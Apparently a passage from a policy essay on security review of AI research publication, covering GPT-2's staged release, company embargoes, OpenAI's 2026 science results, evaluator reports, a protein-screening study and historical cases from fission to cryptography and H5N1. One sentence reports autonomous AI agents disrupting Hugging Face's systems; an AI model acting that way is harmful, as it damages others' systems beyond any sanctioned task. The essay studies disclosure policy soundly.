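Many machine learning researchers objected. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) reports that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others suggested renaming it "ClosedAI". From May, OpenAI offered the two largest versions to a few partners working on ways to counter misuse. Crootof points out that this also reduced a common problem with secrecy, that it favours large institutions over small ones.

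OpenAI's partners gave it information that it couldn't easily have collected alone. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles written by GPT-2. The largest version averaged 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, so the last step in the release raised credibility only slightly. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised text from the largest version about 95% of the time, but warned that this wasn't accurate enough to use on its own.

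When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is limited reassurance, because a detector that misses one text in twenty can't establish that nobody misused the model. It is also unclear how much withholding the model for the last few months protected against misuse, since the two students at Brown University had put their own copy of the full model online in August.

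The release had more effect on other laboratories. Hugging Face limited the release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large version of Grover, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, rebuilt the full GPT-2 but decided not to publish it, to help establish a norm of careful release.

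AI21 Labs, a start-up, released a model with 345 million weights on the grounds that models of that size were already public. This rule of thumb, based on counterfactual availability, seems sensible for one company. But each release raises the limit for everyone else, so a field that followed the rule would hold back only until somebody broke it.

Several groups voluntarily followed OpenAI's example for most of a year. The drawbacks were modest because the delay was short and OpenAI had said it might release the rest later. No one can tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

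### Security reasons and commercial ones

Companies can use security as an excuse for self-interested secrecy, which Crootof calls the "pretext problem". She proposes that they still disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding the rest, so that outsiders can judge whether the reasons are credible.

OpenAI's reasons for withholding information became harder to judge as its models became more valuable. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have withheld these details for safety reasons alone.

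The best-documented change at another company was made largely for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (models that produce text or images), and researchers had to convince several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

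DeepMind had reportedly blocked a paper that would have made its Gemini model look worse than a rival's. It had also reportedly stopped a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. Someone close to the company disputed the claim about the ChatGPT paper and told the newspaper that DeepMind routinely publishes such findings after warning the affected firm.

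Outsiders can't tell from the length of a six-month embargo whether a company wants to give defenders time to prepare or keep its lead over competitors, but what the company does during those months is better evidence. If the reason is security, it would warn whoever can fix the problem and withhold mainly what helps an attacker. A company protecting its market would instead withhold anything a rival could copy, whether or not it was dangerous. By this standard, security is not a reason to block an unflattering comparison between two models.

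Internal approval processes do work, though. Any company that has one could add questions about military misuse with little effort, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's answers.

### OpenAI's release of scientific results in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI tried several ways of releasing research in mathematics, computer science and physics that its own models had produced. Security was not the reason for the delays in releasing this research, but the episode still tested parts of a publication-stage review, especially the use of outside experts to decide when to release something.

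According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, an unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, and the company was unsure how best to tell mathematicians. It had approached several about joining an advisory board, but they preferred to set up their own group, AGMAI. Its nine members take no payment, publish their advice, and have no power over any company's decisions.

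On 6 October OpenAI put 722 manuscripts online at once. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company followed much of the group's advice, including publishing quickly, but did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the mass release "a demonstration of power" and complained that OpenAI had ignored the group's first recommendation, which was that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all.

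Three weeks later OpenAI announced three more results and handled each one differently. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to make sense of them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, OpenAI published the mathematics directly. It also published the computer science result, while a chosen group wrote an explanation. It gave the physics material to five physicists and let them decide when to release it.

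The physics result was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. OpenAI had the proof on 9 September. In a passage of its announcement quoted in the mathematician Peter Woit's blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, OpenAI said it waited because the work was so long and complex. It first wanted to finish a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. That took until 16 October. The five physicists then kept the proof to themselves because they wanted "to be convinced that it is correct", Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports.

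There was good reason to check. OpenAI had published an earlier proof with a Lean version, and a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't match. Similarly, the physicists Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to support its claim. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, but they also found that it didn't properly credit the earlier work it was built on.

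According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the mathematicians' advisory group objected to giving chosen people early access because access would be unequal, the company would benefit from the experts' reputation, and its selection of experts might be biased. All three objections also apply to a security panel that a company picks for itself.

Woit also objected in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI's secrecy did nothing to stop a misleading claim from spreading, because the company had already announced its result publicly. The secrecy only prevented other experts from challenging the claim for a month. A security panel could do the same damage if it let authors advertise a result while withholding the evidence. For example, if a group announces that its patch hides trucks but withholds the measurements, armies will hear the claim and nobody else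 can check it.

On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they published the Lean version, about a million lines of code, but not the 1,147-page written proof. Woit notes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours other groups had set AI agents to work on the code and begun to publish similar explanations.

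Withholding one artefact achieves little if a machine can recreate it from another that has been published. In the truck patch case, the panel would publish the paper and restrict the code, assuming that a good programmer would need some time to rebuild the code from the paper. AI agents that write programs are making that assumption less reliable. The panel could test it by giving an agent the draft paper and seeing whether it can produce a working patch.

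The physicists released everything else on 25 November and marked each item as unassessed. They still thought a group like theirs should hold material for a short, fixed period and then publish it with an account of its flaws. But they had come to believe that the people who apply a delay policy shouldn't also set it. They wanted physicists to debate the matter first, ideally through a professional society, and promised not to delay anything until that had happened.

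### Who approves an outside evaluator's report?

AI companies also let outsiders examine their models and write reports, and by October 2026 the two sides were arguing over who had final control over publication. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which summarises Reuters reporting, gives the companies' positions. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve the reports of new independent evaluators, but says the evaluators choose their own methods and write their own conclusions. OpenAI says it doesn't insist on editing whole texts but usually removes confidential information.

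The companies say they fear that an evaluator who has seen one laboratory's methods could pass them to a competitor. They are considering whether to have staff watch evaluators at work and whether to bar evaluators from working for several rivals at once. But researchers think the details a company regards as trade secrets are often the ones that reveal a model's risks.

After autonomous AI agents disrupted Hugging Face's systems, outside researchers helped investigate. OpenAI removed non-public information from the final report and also changed its structure, tone and emphasis. The researchers said the main conclusions remained, but a change of emphasis is hard to justify on security grounds because it protects nobody from an attack. More than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection from retaliation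 by the companies.

Here, a company reviews a report about itself before publication. The company may well have a legitimate security reason to cut a passage, such as one that explains how to repeat an attack. Someone outside the company could decide on those cuts, and the published report could state how many there were and what kind of information they removed.

### A protein study under managed access

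In October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. The team included researchers at Microsoft and at organisations that make or screen DNA. Their AI paper went through nearly the full sequence, from a warning to defenders to managed access, clearly for security reasons.

Companies that make custom DNA for laboratories use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so they can stop someone from ordering the gene for a toxin. AI tools for protein design can change much of a protein's sequence while keeping its shape, and perhaps its function, the same. The researchers wanted to know whether the software would miss a toxin rewritten in this way.

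Researchers used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and ran the matching DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them. The researchers told the developers in confidence, and most improved their software. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants the programs missed would be toxic.

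The authors published only after the improved software was in use. They described the problem and the general method but left out the variant sequences and some of the code. Anyone who wants those has to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Its staff check who the applicants are and what they intend to do, and the most hazardous files need the strictest approval. *Science* accepted this in place of the usual public release of data.

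The arrangement was possible because the people who could fix the flaw were few and easy to find, and they could fix it with a software update. In these respects, the flaw was much more like an ordinary software flaw than like adversarial examples.

IBBIS also solved a problem that a university would have, which is how to vet strangers who ask for the patch code. It works on biosecurity every day, so it is better placed to do this than the authors are. Unlike Microsoft, which sells AI, it has no financial stake in the result. No comparable body exists for military uses of machine learning.

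The protection is only partial, because the design tools were already public and a capable team could generate its own variants. The team couldn't easily reproduce the record of which variants had escaped detection, which is the part the authors restricted. They also set out a procedure for opening the files if IBBIS and its advisers conclude that the information is no longer dangerous.

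## What happened when other sciences reviewed papers for security?

Scientists have been trying to keep dangerous results out of print since 1939, when a few physicists realised that uranium might make a bomb. Cryptographers, virologists and German universities later tried their own reviews, which differed in who ran them and what powers those people had.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, these could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted scientists outside the dictatorships to keep such results among themselves. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to help. According to Weart's *Scientists with a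 secret*, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

By the middle of March 1939, the Columbia physicists had found that fission released neutrons, roughly two per split. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard then persuaded his colleagues to ask the journal to delay publishing them. Fermi hated the idea but agreed to follow the majority.

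Only one other group, led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris, was doing the same experiment. Szilard's friends cabled the group a plan much like managed access. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

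Joliot refused to join the pact. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group had already published the news that fission releases neutrons. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen press reports wrongly suggesting that a Washington laboratory had already announced their result. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy and published too.

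On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries started official research. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, journals around the world had printed almost a hundred articles on fission by October.

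In 1940 Szilard tried again to prevent publication, one paper at a time. He held back his own calculations for a reactor and talked a graduate student into withholding a thesis that was already in proof. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs, but the head of the Columbia group eventually sided with Szilard. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper that predicted the element now called plutonium, though he hadn't realised that it described the easiest route to a bomb.

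On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's route. They hadn't seen the connection with fission either. A review that relied on authors to declare the dangers of their work would have missed both papers.

The Berkeley letter drew protests from as far away as Britain. It also helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was already organising a National Research Council committee to check papers before publication. Smyth describes the procedure in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other five members of a subcommittee on uranium and then told the editor their decision. They approved some papers for publication and showed the rest only to a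 limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

The committee had no legal power, but within a year 237 journals across every field related to defence were cooperating with it or its parent committee. They did so mainly because of the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

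Weart doesn't say how many papers were withheld. According to Smyth, the committee soon had almost nothing left to review, because most physicists had joined the war effort. The government also took control of uranium research. According to a Department of Energy history, Vannevar Bush, the official in charge, blocked further articles and barred foreign-born scientists from the uranium committee. That excluded Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the censorship. The withheld papers appeared in 1946. APS News (2024) quotes a letter in which the editor of the *Physical Review* warned that printing them might cause "some publicity and possible criticism".

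The measurement of carbon may have been the most valuable secret. The kind of reactor Szilard had in mind needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's group at Columbia had found that carbon would work. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that it wouldn't. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the Columbia measurement might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. That caution is right, because a German reactor would still have been a long way from a bomb.

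Secrecy also suggested that there was a weapons project to hide. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build its own. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, but Soviet spies had already confirmed the Western work, so it is hard to say how much his letter mattered. He could infer from the missing articles that a project existed, but he couldn't learn anything from them about carbon or plutonium.

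The censorship itself was public knowledge. TIME reported on it during the war and noted that the *Physical Review* had so little new research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Breit's committee was mostly physicists reviewing other physicists' work. In cryptography, the study of codes, the reviewer was an intelligence agency with its own interest in the result.

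In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had been almost alone in studying cryptography. The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without secret material, but still considered their technique classified. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, who turned out to be an NSA employee, warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that such work might break export laws. Hellman spoke at the society's conference that October anyway. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, he also presented two students' papers, because the university would have found the students harder to defend.

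In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, about funding proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. They had helped invent RSA, one of the first practical systems based on Diffie and Hellman's idea. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the NSA had decided that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men ask the NSA for support instead. The dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times* that August.

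In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, proposed a compromise in which authors would send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and an advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors would remain free to publish even if the NSA objected. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau saw this as the end of mathematicians' freedom from government control, a freedom that physicists had lost at Los Alamos and biologists had lost in 1976, when the United States began to regulate experiments with recombinant DNA.

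The voluntary scheme was less of a threat than she feared, because the NSA couldn't enforce it. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists other causes of conflict between academics and the agency, including the NSA's review of talks for open meetings and clauses in government grants that required review before publication. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's two students. Someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet. By then banks and software companies needed encryption for their own products, and they and the researchers they hired had little to gain from voluntarily promising to consult the NSA.

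The NSA knew more about the threat than any academic panel could, but it couldn't share what it knew. British government mathematicians had secretly discovered public-key cryptography a few years before Diffie and Hellman. An NSA reviewer who knew this would have had evidence about how soon other states could get the method, but couldn't have shown it to the authors. Authors therefore had to take the agency's objections on trust, and many of them suspected that it mainly wanted foreigners' codes to stay easy to break. In hindsight they were right to resist, because methods that grew out of the published work now protect payments and private messages all over the world.

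### Bird flu in 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams altered it so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human airways. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo.

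Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta before any security body had reviewed his paper. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both teams to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, because it feared that terrorists could use them to make a weapon. The board had no power to stop the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, but the government had paid for the research and passed on the request.

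In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days to allow time for debate. The pause lasted about a year. Researchers kept to it partly because few laboratories could do the work, and those laboratories depended on public money.

The board wanted health officials and scientists with a good reason to receive the missing details. The editor of *Science* said his decision would depend heavily on whether the government made a clear plan to provide them, but the government couldn't set up a system quickly. In March the board read revised manuscripts, heard new evidence about the risks and benefits, and reversed its advice. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

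The Dutch government also demanded that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his manuscript to an international journal. The American debate had taken the government by surprise, and it saw a licence as the only instrument it had, according to a presentation hosted by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021). Export rules usually apply to goods and technology, and this seems to have been the first time a European government had demanded this of scientists. In April Fouchier refused to apply, saying his team was sure the law didn't require a permit, CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He then applied under protest, and the government granted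 the licence on 27 April.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, with some amendments but without the cuts the board had first wanted. The review delayed two papers by roughly half a year.

Erasmus went to court over the licence, and in September 2013 a Dutch court ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the ruling meant that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need permits. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in 2015 (UNODA dates the decision to 22 June, Arms Control Law to 15 July). The appeal court held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received his licence. The appeal removed the precedent but didn't settle whether a scientist needs a licence to publish.

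When the officials in Washington and The Hague considered the papers, the experiments were over and Fouchier had already spoken about his in public. The officials could only try to limit the details that were published, and they had no way to do so that satisfied the journals. They lacked a channel like IBBIS, the non-profit that now holds the restricted files from the 2025 protein study.

### American biology policy since 2024

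Since the H5N1 dispute, the US government has placed more emphasis on checking projects before they start. In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined earlier rules on dual-use research and on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The policy requires researchers to check first whether their project uses a listed pathogen or toxin and might produce one of several listed outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or resist treatment. If so, their institution reviews the project and plans how to reduce the risk, including how to communicate the results. The funding agency can refuse to fund the project.

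On 5 May 2025, a day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His executive order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful in certain ways. Institutions that break the new rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The White House missed the September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy.

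The 2024 policy and the 2025 order both work mainly through federal funding, though the order also asked for a plan to cover research without it. A similar policy for machine learning would leave out much more research, because companies pay for so much of the work.

### Germany's university committees

German universities have the broadest system, because it covers every discipline. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked institutions to set up committees on the ethics of security-relevant research. They define this as research that others could misuse to harm people, property, the environment or peace. They call such research "of concern" if someone could misuse the results directly and the damage could be significant.

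The committees usually only advise, and the researchers decide what to do. Universities and funders can add pressure, though. The German Research Foundation asks applicants to explain the benefits and risks of a project that someone could directly misuse. The federal research ministry requires applicants to consult their committee first, if they have one, in some calls for proposals on the bioeconomy and quantum technology.

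By September 2024 there were at least 122 such committees or similar bodies, advising more than 300 institutions, according to Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*. Four surveys found 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per committee over eight years. The committees advised outright against nine of the projects. The real caseload is probably higher, because only about half the contact people answered the latest survey.

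That survey covered 2022 and 2023 and found 30 cases. Seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science, the category where an AI project would most likely appear. The contact people didn't name the field for the other 15, so the number in computer science could be higher.

Committees took between a week and three months to give their advice. They approved at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions. One committee told researchers working on potentially pandemic pathogens to bring back any risky results before publishing them. In effect, this combines a review of the project with a review before publication, and it would suit the truck patch well. A committee could approve a study of how reliable aerial detectors are, on condition that the researchers return if they find a pattern that works outdoors.

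Other decisions depended more on the researchers' partners than on their methods. A committee rejected an energy project because it considered the project arms cooperation. Another project got a negative vote because its Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military. A third, on simulation software, got a partly negative opinion because its commercial partners had ties to the military. A reviewer who reads only the finished paper would miss these arrangements.

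The caseload may be low because worrying research is rare in universities, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert conclude. It may also be low because many researchers don't know the committees exist. Contact people estimated on average that fewer than half of the people at their institution knew about its committee. A machine learning conference could avoid this problem by putting the questions in its submission form.

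### How does machine learning differ?

The main differences appear when machine learning is set beside the three fields that tried to restrict particular results.

| Feature | Fission, 1939–1940 | Cryptography, around 1980 | H5N1, 2011–2012 | Machine learning now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | A few laboratories | A small community | Two teams | Tens of thousands |
| Special materials | Uranium and strong neutron sources | None | Live virus and a secure laboratory | Often one graphics card, but vast computing power for the largest models |
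| Time from finished paper to readers | About two weeks at best | Months | Months | Hours |
| Private funding | Little | Some | Little | A great deal |
| Can reviewers list the danger in advance? | Largely | By topic only | Largely | Only in narrow areas |

**The number of researchers** affects both how many papers reviewers must read and how many people must agree. Breit's group of six could work by post. If ICLR's organisers had sent only 1% of their 2025 submissions to a security panel, it would have had about 117 papers to read, nearly as many as the cases the German surveys found in eight years. Getting researchers to agree is even harder. In March 1939 there were only two groups to persuade, and the attempt still failed.

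The war later made it easier for the physicists to agree. By June 1940 France had fallen, and most of the scientists whose journals cooperated with Breit feared a German bomb. Machine learning conferences, by contrast, include researchers from rival states, so an American reviewer and a Chinese reviewer may each see the other's army as the threat.

A lack of **special materials** slows a rival down even if the secret gets out. Germany's shortage of deuterium is an example, and anyone who wanted to repeat Fouchier's experiment needed animals, a secure laboratory and trained staff. Copying the truck patch takes a computer and a large printer, so little else stops an attacker once the code is public. But few organisations can afford to train the largest AI models, so withholding the weights denies most attackers something they couldn't make themselves.

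**Speed** matters because reviewers need a chance to act before publication. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, and even the French result took 15 days to appear in print. Machine learning authors can post a preprint the day they finish it, so a committee like Breit's could no longer rely on editors to send it papers.

The American government enforces its rules for biology mainly through public funding, so similar rules for machine learning would cover universities with federal grants but not a company that pays for its own research. A company can still order its staff not to publish, but it makes that decision itself, and the government has no grant to withdraw if the company decides badly.

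The last difference, **whether reviewers can list the danger in advance**, is probably the hardest to overcome. A biologist can usually tell at the start whether a project involves a listed virus. A rule covering every paper on uranium and neutrons would have flagged even the Berkeley letter, whose authors saw nothing dangerous in it. A similar rule for object detection would flag the truck patch, but also thousands of papers on traffic, farming and medical scans. Cryptography had a similar problem, because results about ordinary numbers could turn out to matter for codes.

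Short lists could still work for releases that are nearly ready to use, such as printable patterns that hide military vehicles. Such lists would miss a general method like the first fast attack on image classifiers, but the case for withholding that attack was weak anyway.

### What could AI researchers copy?

Breit's promise of credit is the easiest thing to copy. Young researchers can't be expected to give up a publication for nothing, and Szilard even suggested extra pay for those who did. A conference could accept a paper, record the date and list it under a vague title until the authors can release it. It should also set a date to review the paper again. The physicists waited six years, until 1946, but few machine learning results would still be worth much to their authors after that long.

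A panel should also find out who will hold the sensitive files before it asks authors to remove anything. Otherwise it may end up like the American biosecurity board, which asked for details to be removed before the government had any way to share them.

The NSA's experience suggests that intelligence agencies should advise on publication decisions but not make them. An official could tell a university that a patch works against a detector now in service, and the university could consider that. But the official shouldn't have the only vote, because an agency that attacks other countries' systems may want a weakness to stay unknown.

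It also matters who asks researchers to withhold results. Joliot's group might have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist had written to them. A request from the heads of several rival laboratories, sent before any of them had published, would be harder to dismiss than one from a couple of worried colleagues.

Flerov's discovery is a warning mainly for large companies. Outsiders are unlikely to notice if a conference holds back one paper among thousands, but if a company has published on a subject for years and suddenly stops, its rivals can guess that the subject is worth investigating. The company could reduce that risk by continuing to publish harmless work on the subject. Breit's committee could hardly have arranged this once most of the country's nuclear physicists had gone to work on the war.

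## Can a government require review or stop a paper?

In the United States, the government's power to review or stop a paper depends mostly on who paid for the research and whether the authors mean to share it with everyone. The government can keep its own research secret, punish people who pass restricted know-how to foreigners, and attach conditions to its grants and contracts. It has very little power over a civilian paper whose authors used no secret information, though some other governments have more.

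### Classification and the 1985 directive

Officials classify information by marking it secret, and then only people they have cleared may see it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets them classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. The order also forbids them to classify basic research that has no clear connection with national security. The Pentagon could therefore classify a truck patch that it paid a contractor to develop, but not the same patch if university researchers designed it with a charity's money.

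Two statutes give the government more control over private work. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the patent office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency believes disclosure would harm national security. The office could issue such an order for the truck patch, but only if the group applied for a patent before putting the work online.

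In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American science. In August 1982, authors withdrew more than 100 papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the Defense Department warned that presenting them might break export law. Scientists protested, and in September 1985 President Reagan settled much of the argument with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

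The directive covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It doesn't cover a company's product development. The main rule is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency has to classify it, and should consider doing so before awarding the money. Officials may restrict unclassified work or its publication only where a statute allows it.

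NSDD-189 thus leaves almost no room for a category of research that is unclassified but too sensitive to publish. Most of the papers in this debate would fall into that category. Any president could replace the directive, because it isn't a statute, but the Bush administration reaffirmed it in November 2001, when fear of terrorism was high.

### Why the export rules favour full publication

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian items with military uses. Its rules also cover software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Showing technology to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory counts as a "deemed export" to that colleague's country. The State Department has stricter rules for weapons.

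Published information falls outside the BIS rules. Software and technology count as published once anyone can get them, for instance from a library, an open conference or a public website, and pass them on freely. Authors may send a manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers without a licence if they intend to publish it. The rules also exclude the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* links the exclusion for published material to the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

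The truck patch group could therefore post its paper and code for anyone, including hostile armies, without a BIS licence. But if its university panel decides to share the code only with vetted users, the group no longer intends to publish the code, and the exclusions no longer cover it. The group would then have to check whether it needed a licence for each foreign user. Often it wouldn't, but it would still take on paperwork and a risk of mistakes that it could have avoided by publishing the code openly.

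Under the rules, research that authors voluntarily submit to a US government review still counts as intended for publication if they follow its outcome. The rules have no such provision for review by a university's own panel.

BIS has also made an exception for some files that are nearly ready to use. Since 2020 its rules have covered gun designs even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Printable patterns for hiding trucks are more like those files than like a paper, so BIS could try to write a similar exception for them, which it would then have to defend in court.

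### The hydrogen bomb and the encryption program

Prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, and American courts are far less willing to allow it than to allow punishment afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

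In March 1979 the government persuaded Judge Robert Warren to bar *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act covered the article even though Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. Warren didn't think the article would let an amateur build a bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Such a country would be in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, able to use the knowledge but not to discover it quickly.

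The restraint lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher found a report with similar information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had put it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, before the appeals court had ruled, and the magazine published the article in November.

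The case gives little support for stopping a machine learning paper. The ruling came from a single trial judge, concerned one of the most destructive weapons ever built, and relied on a statute that covers only nuclear information. Congress has not passed a similar statute for AI.

The litigation over Daniel Bernstein's encryption program is a closer precedent because it concerned source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. In 1992 Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the program, called Snuffle, and a paper describing it. Officials classed both as munitions but exempted the paper after he sued in 1995.

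A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed, two to one. The panel objected that officials could refuse a licence on almost any ground, faced no firm deadline, and didn't have to defend a refusal in court. The appeal court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people post encryption source code after notifying officials, and the case never produced a binding ruling.

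Other courts have left the question partly open. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export Bruce Schneier's cryptography textbook but required a licence for a disk containing the code printed in the book. A trial judge accepted that distinction in 1996. In 2000, in a different case, an appeal court covering Ohio and three other states held that the First Amendment protects source code but didn't decide whether the export rules were valid.

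A government that tried to block the truck patch paper would therefore probably lose. It would have a better chance of blocking the code, because code does something when it is run, and a better chance still of blocking the printable patterns, because they explain almost nothing to a reader.

### What can the American government still control?

A government can control know-how that researchers never meant to publish. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to improve the wings of drones. He gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to restricted technical data and took some of it to China. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the weapons export law, and he received a four-year prison sentence. The charges concerned who saw the data, and wouldn't have covered a paper on fundamental research.

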